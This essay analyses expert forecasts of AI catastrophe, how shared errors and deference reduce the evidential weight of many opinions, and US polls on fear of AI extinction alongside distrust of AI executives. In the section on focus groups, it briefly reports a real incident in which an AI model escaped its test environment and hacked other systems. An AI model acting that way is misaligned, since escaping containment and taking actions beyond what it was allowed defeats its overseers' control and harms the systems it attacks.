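Forecasters usually give lower figures. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that combines their predictions, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among people with excellent records of predicting world events and 3 percent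 among AI specialists.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise, and these forecasters have them. But their records come mostly from questions about the next few months or years, where the past is a good guide. They thought there was about a 2 percent chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists thought there was about a 9 percent chance. An AI did it in the summer of 2025. Both groups greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve, though this is only one question.

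Scholars of institutions know most about whether governments would act in time. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected AI governance to look like by 2035. CFR reports that more than 80 percent expected it to be fragmented and that only 5 percent thought domestic bodies such as courts and regulators would keep up. Their pessimism is evidence for the last step in the example but not for the first two. Listeners would do best to trust each group mainly on the step it understands, but people usually quote a single number from a famous person who has had to guess at most of the steps.

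### Whom the experts rely on

Experts also defer to one another. In October 2022, Sam Clarke, who worked on AI governance, asked readers of two online forums popular with effective altruists and rationalists whom they relied on most for AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. The 91 respondents most often named either themselves or Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long forecast based on how much computing power such an AI might need. Each of these answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky came next.

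These readers were volunteers and may not resemble researchers at AI companies. They were sensible to rely on Cotra, since few people have time to do that much work on a forecast. But if her estimate of the computing power was wrong, the same mistake would affect dozens of other people's timelines. Anyone who treated those people's opinions as separate support for her forecast would be counting the same forecast many times.

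Ben Garfinkel, who wrote the forum post on deference to Yudkowsky's risk estimates, had a similar worry. He thought many people were adopting Yudkowsky's extreme pessimism partly out of respect for him, and that Yudkowsky's record of dramatic forecasts didn't justify this deference. Around the turn of the century, for example, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to threaten human survival by about 2010. Critics of the post could fairly reply that Yudkowsky was very young at the time and later disowned some of those views. A fair record would also include that he took the possibility of powerful AI seriously long before most computer scientists did.

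In a small study in 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate introductions to AI safety. As Field mentions, such researchers prefer technical material written by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical work. They rated an essay by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt highest and pieces by Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith lowest. Cotra, on whom Clarke's respondents relied most, was therefore one of the least persuasive writers to people outside their circle. The ratings may reflect the quality of the essays, or the researchers may trust people with backgrounds like their own, much as salient value similarity would predict.

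Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI safety has its own epistemic culture, meaning shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. They described a community that grew out of effective altruism and related movements, and whose forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions support one another. A student might learn about the danger from AI on a forum, get career advice from people who believe in it, win a prize for an essay on it and then join a research group with the same donors. The student meets people who take the danger seriously at every stage, and their judgements may seem independent even though they come from the same community.

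The closeness of a community isn't evidence that its beliefs are false. Medical students also learn from a small number of textbooks and teachers, and their agreement that smoking causes cancer is well founded. But many outsiders have tested that claim, while few people outside AI safety have worked through the field's arguments in detail.

Scepticism also spreads socially. Field and colleagues' interviewees, at both companies and universities, generally said that their co-workers thought as they did. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and another participant said that academics who talked about AI rapidly improving itself risked seeming like crackpots. At the companies, leaders encouraged such discussions. Several participants said that strong believers often leave universities for the companies. This would make opinion within each place more uniform even if nobody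 changed anyone else's mind.

### What a hundred opinions are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. Suppose *n* experts are equally accurate on average, and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If their errors are unrelated, *r* is 0, and if they all make exactly the same error, it is 1. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

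*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. The reason is that unrelated errors tend to cancel out when one takes an average, while shared errors remain. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 100 / 30.7, or about 3.

| Average correlation | 10 opinions are worth | 100 opinions are worth | 1,580 opinions are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,580 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
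| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between experts' opinions is *r*, those opinions can never be more informative than 1/*r* independent ones, however many experts there are. At a correlation of 0.3, the 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey would be hardly more informative about the danger than 100 would. They would still be far more informative about what AI researchers believe, which is what the survey set out to measure.

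Nobody knows the real correlation between experts' errors in forecasts of extinction. Measuring it would require comparing many experts' forecasts with what happened on many questions. The wide range of estimates doesn't show that the correlation is low. Suppose 100 experts belong to two equal camps, with a correlation of 0.6 between errors within each camp and none between the camps. The camps might disagree completely, but the average correlation would still be about 0.3, so the 100 opinions would be worth only about three independent ones.

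In that example, another 50 people in one of the camps would add about a hundredth of an opinion to its value. One equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to everyone else's would add a whole opinion, if the listener gave that person enough weight. The public would therefore learn less about the danger from another thousand conference authors than from a few capable people from other fields, such as engineers who certify aircraft or historians of arms control. These outsiders would have to study AI first, and they might pick up their teachers' opinions.

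The formula also applies to reassurance. If a hundred executives and investors call AI safe enough because they have all heard the same argument about jet engines, their opinions together provide little more evidence than one of them would alone.

### Separating one's own impression from one's overall view

One remedy is for experts to report two numbers. The first is their own impression, meaning what they would think if they ignored other people's conclusions. The second is their overall view, which takes those conclusions into account. An expert should normally act on the overall view, since it uses more information. But someone combining several experts' opinions should use the experts' own impressions, to avoid counting the same opinion more than once.

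Suppose three researchers independently estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, one at 30 percent and the other two at 5 percent. The average is about 13 percent. If the other two then hear the 30 percent figure and move two-fifths of the way towards it, which is about how far people usually move towards advice, they will both say 15 percent and the average will rise to 20 percent. It rises even though nobody has learned anything new about AI, because the first researcher's opinion now carries 60 percent of the weight in the average instead of a third.

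Hinton has said that his own impression puts the danger above 50 percent, but that he usually says 10 to 20 percent because other people think it is smaller. LeCun is among the best known of those people, so anyone who averages Hinton's usual figure with LeCun's is probably counting LeCun's opinion twice. Using 50 percent for Hinton instead of 15 raises the mean of the three prize-winners' estimates from about 12 percent to 23 percent. Bengio may also have adjusted his figure somewhat to allow for people who disagree.

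Hinton's case also shows a practical difficulty with this remedy. A headline that he sees a greater than even chance of catastrophe would accurately report his own impression but mislead readers about what he believes overall. An expert who expects such a headline may give only the safer number. Campaigners could also quote whichever number was more useful to them.

Many experts have no impression of their own to report. The researchers who told AI Impacts that they had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines may have got their 5 percent estimate from a news story about an earlier survey. If they were asked to ignore what other people think, they would have almost nothing to go on, and might honestly have to leave the question blank. Survey designers could allow for this by asking people how they arrived at their estimate and whose estimate they had heard first.

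Even people who have thought hard about the question can't easily tell which of their ideas are their own. They can set aside Yudkowsky's estimate, but they may have learned to worry about self-preservation from him or from someone who had read him. Academics who set aside LeCun's estimate may still have learned from their teachers that predictions of powerful AI are always wrong. Two researchers who each worked carefully through the same essay and missed the same flaw would both truthfully report their own impression, but their judgements would not be independent.

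## Why most Americans distrust AI leaders yet share their fear

Most Americans say they worry that AI could threaten human survival, as several heads of AI companies have warned, but most also say they don't trust the people who run these companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were very (38 percent) or somewhat (35 percent) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, 74 percent said "not so much" (29 percent) or not at all (45 percent), and only 3 percent said a lot. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September, which was about two weeks after Coxon's resignation.

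Since 74 and 73 percent add up to 147, at least 47 percent of adults must both distrust the leaders and be concerned about survival. If the two answers were unrelated, the figure would be about 54 percent. So roughly half of adults, and perhaps many more, share a fear with leaders they don't trust.

### What people were answering

Being concerned about a danger is different from thinking it likely. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone can reasonably be very concerned, and someone who sees a 20 percent chance may have decided not to worry about things they can't control. Quinnipiac's wording also made it easy to report concern, because it said only that future AI "could potentially" threaten survival.

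Most people also did not have the same fear as Amodei or Hubinger. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone who mainly fears misuse may well see the heads of AI companies as people who could misuse AI.

Distrust can also mean several things. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that in a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of Americans aged 18 to 34, more than three in four did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70 percent said the same of Altman and Zuckerberg. The question was about how the executives would behave. A person can expect an executive to behave badly and still believe his warning that his product is dangerous, just as a tenant who distrusts a landlord can believe his admission that the wiring is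 faulty.

A poll for Politico came closer to measuring whether people believe the warnings. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. The total is 63 percent, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

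About half of those polled said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their warnings, while 26 percent said the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that the public was largely "buying" what the leaders say. That goes too far, because about a quarter of people chose neither answer, and those who called the leaders sincere did not say they were right. If 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk and about 50 percent thought the leaders sincere, at least about 13 percent saw the risk but did not say the leaders were sincere.

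Together, the two polls partly explain the puzzle. Only 24 percent of Quinnipiac's sample had some or a lot of trust in AI leaders, but about half of Politico's thought the leaders meant their warnings. If both samples represent the same public, at least a quarter of Americans think the leaders are sincere about the danger but don't trust them in general.

### Fear before September

The warnings of September 2026 can't have created most of this fear, because much of it already existed. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent chose the most worried answer and 27 percent the second most worried. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, the figures were 18 and 25 percent. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology", without naming AI, and 41 percent were concerned.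 *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

| When | What people agreed to | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | The same | 43% | YouGov |
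| Early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain |
| Mid-September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Late September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The questions in the table changed along with the dates, so these polls can't show how much, if any, of the sudden rise in September is real. More people will agree that a risk is moderate than that extinction is likely, and even more will be concerned about something that could happen.

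Polls that repeat the same question are more useful. Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share saying "more concerned" rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023. During those months, ChatGPT came into wide use, Hinton left Google and the chief executives signed their statement about extinction, so the increase could be a response to the technology, the warnings or both. The share has hardly changed since, despite three more years of warnings, and was again 52 percent in June 2026.

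In Quinnipiac's late-September poll, 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. Over the same six months, the share opposed to a new data centre in their own community rose from 65 to 72 percent. People evidently could change their minds about AI in that time, but the warnings did not noticeably change what they expected from it day to day. However, a warning about extinction might not affect expectations about daily life.

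Americans were gloomy about AI well before Coxon resigned. Between February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 42 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, while only 17 percent expected a positive effect. Nearly two-thirds, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

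The autumn polls show a political gap that was absent from Pew's figures a year earlier. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. In an Associated Press and NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

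The gap is smaller on other questions. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump's, and the two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people and want to slow AI development without stopping it.

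All these polls may make the fear look stronger than it is. In Jain's survey, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25 percent thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, so almost nobody who expected AI to end humanity treated it as a leading political concern. They may have thought politicians could do nothing about it, but more probably, many of them gave a quick answer to a question they seldom think about.

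### Competent but not trusted

Americans distrust others in the field besides the heads of AI companies. For *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked national samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists or scientists in general on 13 qualities, using a scale from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable).

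| | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Don't cause unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Americans rated AI scientists 0.26 points below scientists in general on competence, but 0.59 points below on trustworthiness and 0.52 on shared values. They therefore mostly accept that AI scientists are competent but doubt their honesty and aims. This combination is alarming in people who build powerful machines, because competent people with bad intentions are more likely to get the machines to work.

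Walter and colleagues asked about "AI scientists" in general, so some respondents were probably thinking of company executives and others of professors. The low ratings may be unfair to Bengio and other academics in this category who have criticised the companies.

These ratings differed little by politics. On a combined score, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. The two groups may since have moved apart in their opinions of AI scientists, as they have in their fear of extinction.

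### Changing the messenger

If distrust of AI leaders made people reject warnings, the same warning should work better when someone else gives it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans that varied the messenger. Some participants read a message from either a scientist or a journalist saying that AI helps or harms the environment, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

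Bad news lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. Good news raised it by 20 points when it came from the scientist and by 21 when it came from the journalist. Among the many outcomes measured, the messenger made a significant difference to only one: how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI. With that many outcomes, one such result could easily be chance.

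This is good evidence that people respond to a message's content, but weak evidence about AI executives. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists. Neither messenger had any money at stake, and the subject was electricity and emissions, not catastrophe.

In July and August 2026, Engagious, a research firm that tests political messages, ran two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script in favour of AI safety rules (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In the first round, the script told people to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a real incident in which an AI model had escaped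 its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. People who had thought the danger far-fetched now found it plausible.

The incident may have worked better because people could believe it without trusting an executive. The conservatives in the first round had been given only the opinions of three famous men, whereas an event is a reason to worry no matter who describes it.

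But focus groups can't show how common a reaction is. Engagious gives no sample sizes, and the participants heard one another, so a few horrified people could have influenced the rest. The second script also dropped an argument that AI makes people stupider, added one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. To rule them out, Engagious would have had to randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in the executives and the incident.

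### Whether bad news is easier to believe

One explanation is that people believe bad news more readily than good news, whoever it comes from. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He had asked students how imaginary events at a nuclear power station would affect their trust in its managers, and they said bad events would affect it much more than good ones. Slovic also thought that people find sources of bad news more credible. In *Better Negative than Positive?* (2001), Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that people had more confidence in research that reported a health risk than in research that reported none.

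If the same is true of AI, an executive whom people distrust could still frighten them but would have trouble reassuring them. The Engagious groups fit this to some extent, because they also heard a script full of optimistic claims about AI and did not believe much of what it promised about health, food and the economy. However, Engagious itself considered many of the script's arguments weak, which may be why the groups were not persuaded.

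Brodeur and colleagues found mixed results. People who read that AI harms the environment also lowered their rating of its effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, while people who read good news about AI and the environment raised theirs by only 1.8 points, which could have been chance. But the good news was mostly about saving energy in buildings and the bad news was about AI more broadly, so it is not surprising that the bad news affected a wider range of opinions. On practical questions, the good news often had a stronger effect. It raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, while the bad news lowered it by 6, and only the good news changed which thermostat people preferred.

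A preference for bad news also can't explain why the executives' dire warnings didn't move conservatives in the first Engagious round. At most, it makes people somewhat more willing to accept a warning they already have another reason to believe.

### Fear of the maker

Distrusting a company can be a reason to fear what it makes. Suppose two people think AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the companies are careful and a 30 percent chance if they are reckless. If the first person is 80 percent sure the companies are careful, they should put the overall chance at 10 percent. If the second is only 20 percent sure, they should put it at 25 percent. The second person is more worried because they trust the companies less, and neither estimate relies on what executives say.

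On this explanation there is no puzzle, because people are afraid partly because they distrust AI leaders. The timing fits, since both the distrust and much of the fear existed before September. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, as one would expect if people think the companies won't be careful unless somebody checks. Fight for the Future similarly distrusted the executives but still took the danger seriously.

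Amodei has given a similar account himself. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said Amodei's warnings had contributed to the public reaction against AI, especially against data centres, and urged him to be a more positive advocate for the industry. Amodei agreed that the public dislikes AI and that this is a serious problem, Сизов (2026) reported in *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»*. But he said his writing had given about equal space to risks and benefits, and denied that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause of the reaction. He called it "a crisis of trust", as quoted in English in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*. He thought ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and always suspect them of finding some new way to cheat the public.

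That account suits Amodei because it means his warnings did the industry little harm, while Baker's view suits an investor who would like to hear fewer warnings. The polls support Amodei on the main point, since Pew's figure stayed flat during three years in which he and others kept warning. But they don't rule out that the warnings had some effect, because Pew's one large increase came in the same months as the first prominent ones. A general loss of trust also doesn't explain why fear of extinction rose so much among liberals but not at all among conservatives.

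Dario Amodei put some of the blame on AI companies rather than all of it on the public's suspicions. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, reports that he called this failure to deliver the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own. A person who has heard for years that AI will cure diseases, but has seen mainly chatbots and a higher electricity bill, has some reason for distrust unrelated to extinction.

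Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) found that trust matters most when people judge hazards they know little about. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 53 percent of adults said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, so distrust could have a large effect on how dangerous AI seems to them.

### A warning as an admission

People may also believe a warning from someone they distrust because they hear it as an admission. A company that would say anything to sell its product has every reason to call it safe, so listeners learn more from its warning that the product could kill them than from its assurances.

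Suppose people think an AI company would publicly admit to a catastrophic danger 20 percent of the time if the danger were real and 2 percent of the time if it were not, and would otherwise say its product was safe. An admission should then raise a listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 5 percent to about 34 percent, while an assurance of safety should lower it only to about 4 percent. A listener can therefore distrust the company, believing it would hide a real danger four times out of five, and still have good reason to be frightened when it admits to one.

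The argument depends on there being only a 2 percent chance that a company would warn about a safe product. People who regard warnings as advertising think this would happen often, so a warning is much weaker evidence of danger to them. Politico's question roughly separates these people from those who think the warnings are sincere. About half of Americans called the leaders sincere, and 26 percent called the warnings marketing. The conservatives in the first Engagious round may mostly have seen the warnings as marketing.

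Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, describes the same effect from the seller's side. Airlines found that mentioning a fear about themselves was worse than saying nothing. If that applies to AI, warnings hurt a company's image, which counts against the theory that they are good advertising. Amodei went further than the airlines when he told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). A listener who believed him would have become more afraid of AI and less trusting of the companies that make it.

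Admitting to a danger doesn't seem to have made young people trust Amodei. According to TechSpot, 24 percent of them trusted him in August, compared with 26 percent for Sundar Pichai of Google, 29 percent for Zuckerberg and 30 percent for Musk. These differences are small. The shares who trusted and distrusted Amodei also add up to about 100 percent, so the survey apparently had no option for people who had never heard of an executive. He is less famous than Musk or Zuckerberg, so some of the distrust may have been unfamiliarity. Still, if people trusted executives more for speaking against their own interest, as the experiment with the drug smuggler suggests they might, the executive best known for warnings would probably be near the top of the list.

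Admissions probably explain some of what happened in September better than they explain people's earlier fear. Before September, two in five Americans were already worried about the end of the human race, though few outside the technology world had likely followed what Amodei said about his own products.

### Whether trust comes first

In all the explanations so far, trust affects how people see a danger. But fear and distrust could also go together without either causing the other. Someone who dislikes AI for any reason, such as losing work to it or living beside a noisy data centre, may come to think both that AI is dangerous and that the people who make it are untrustworthy.

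Studies of food technology provide evidence for this. In *Trust, Perceived Risk, and Attitudes Toward Food Technologies* (2002), Eiser, Miles and Frewer argued that trust and perceived risk may both express a general attitude to a technology. In *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005), Poortinga and Pidgeon compared the two accounts using three sets of British data on genetically modified food, and concluded that people's trust in regulators was better understood as a sign of how acceptable they found the food than as a cause of that acceptance. Their data were correlational, so they could show which account fitted better but not prove that attitudes came first.

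Many Americans distrust AI itself as well as the people selling it. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58 percent had little or no trust in it. Young people gave low ratings to both Amodei, who had long warned of the danger, and Zuckerberg, who had long dismissed it, so they seem to have been judging the industry more than anything the two men had said. Walter and colleagues found that in 2025 people's support for federal funding of AI research depended about twice as much on whether they expected AI science to be beneficial as on how credible they found the scientists. Whether they thought the scientists were biased made no detectable difference.

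General dislike of AI can't be the whole explanation, though. In September, about half described AI's leaders as sincere, which they would have little reason to do if they disliked everything connected with AI. The real incident also changed many minds in the Engagious groups, so people's general attitude to AI had not already determined how dangerous they thought it was.

A more detailed breakdown of Politico's poll would help, but it wouldn't show whether people's views of the leaders shaped their views of the risk or the reverse. Suppose that 40 percent of those who called the warnings marketing saw at least a moderate risk. About 71 percent of everyone else would then have to see one for the overall figure to be 63 percent. That gap could mean that people became worried because they thought the leaders were sincere, but it could equally mean that people who found the danger absurd concluded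 that anyone warning about it must be trying to sell something.

Researchers could test whether distrust or fear comes first by interviewing the same people several times and watching for events that should directly affect only one of the two attitudes. If an AI company's chief executive were convicted of a fraud that had nothing to do with safety, trust in AI leaders would fall. Fear of AI should then rise too if people fear products because of their makers, but not if both attitudes come from a general dislike of the technology. A serious accident at a university laboratory would make people more afraid of AI without giving them a new reason to distrust the companies. If their trust in the companies fell anyway, that would suggest distrust can follow from fear.
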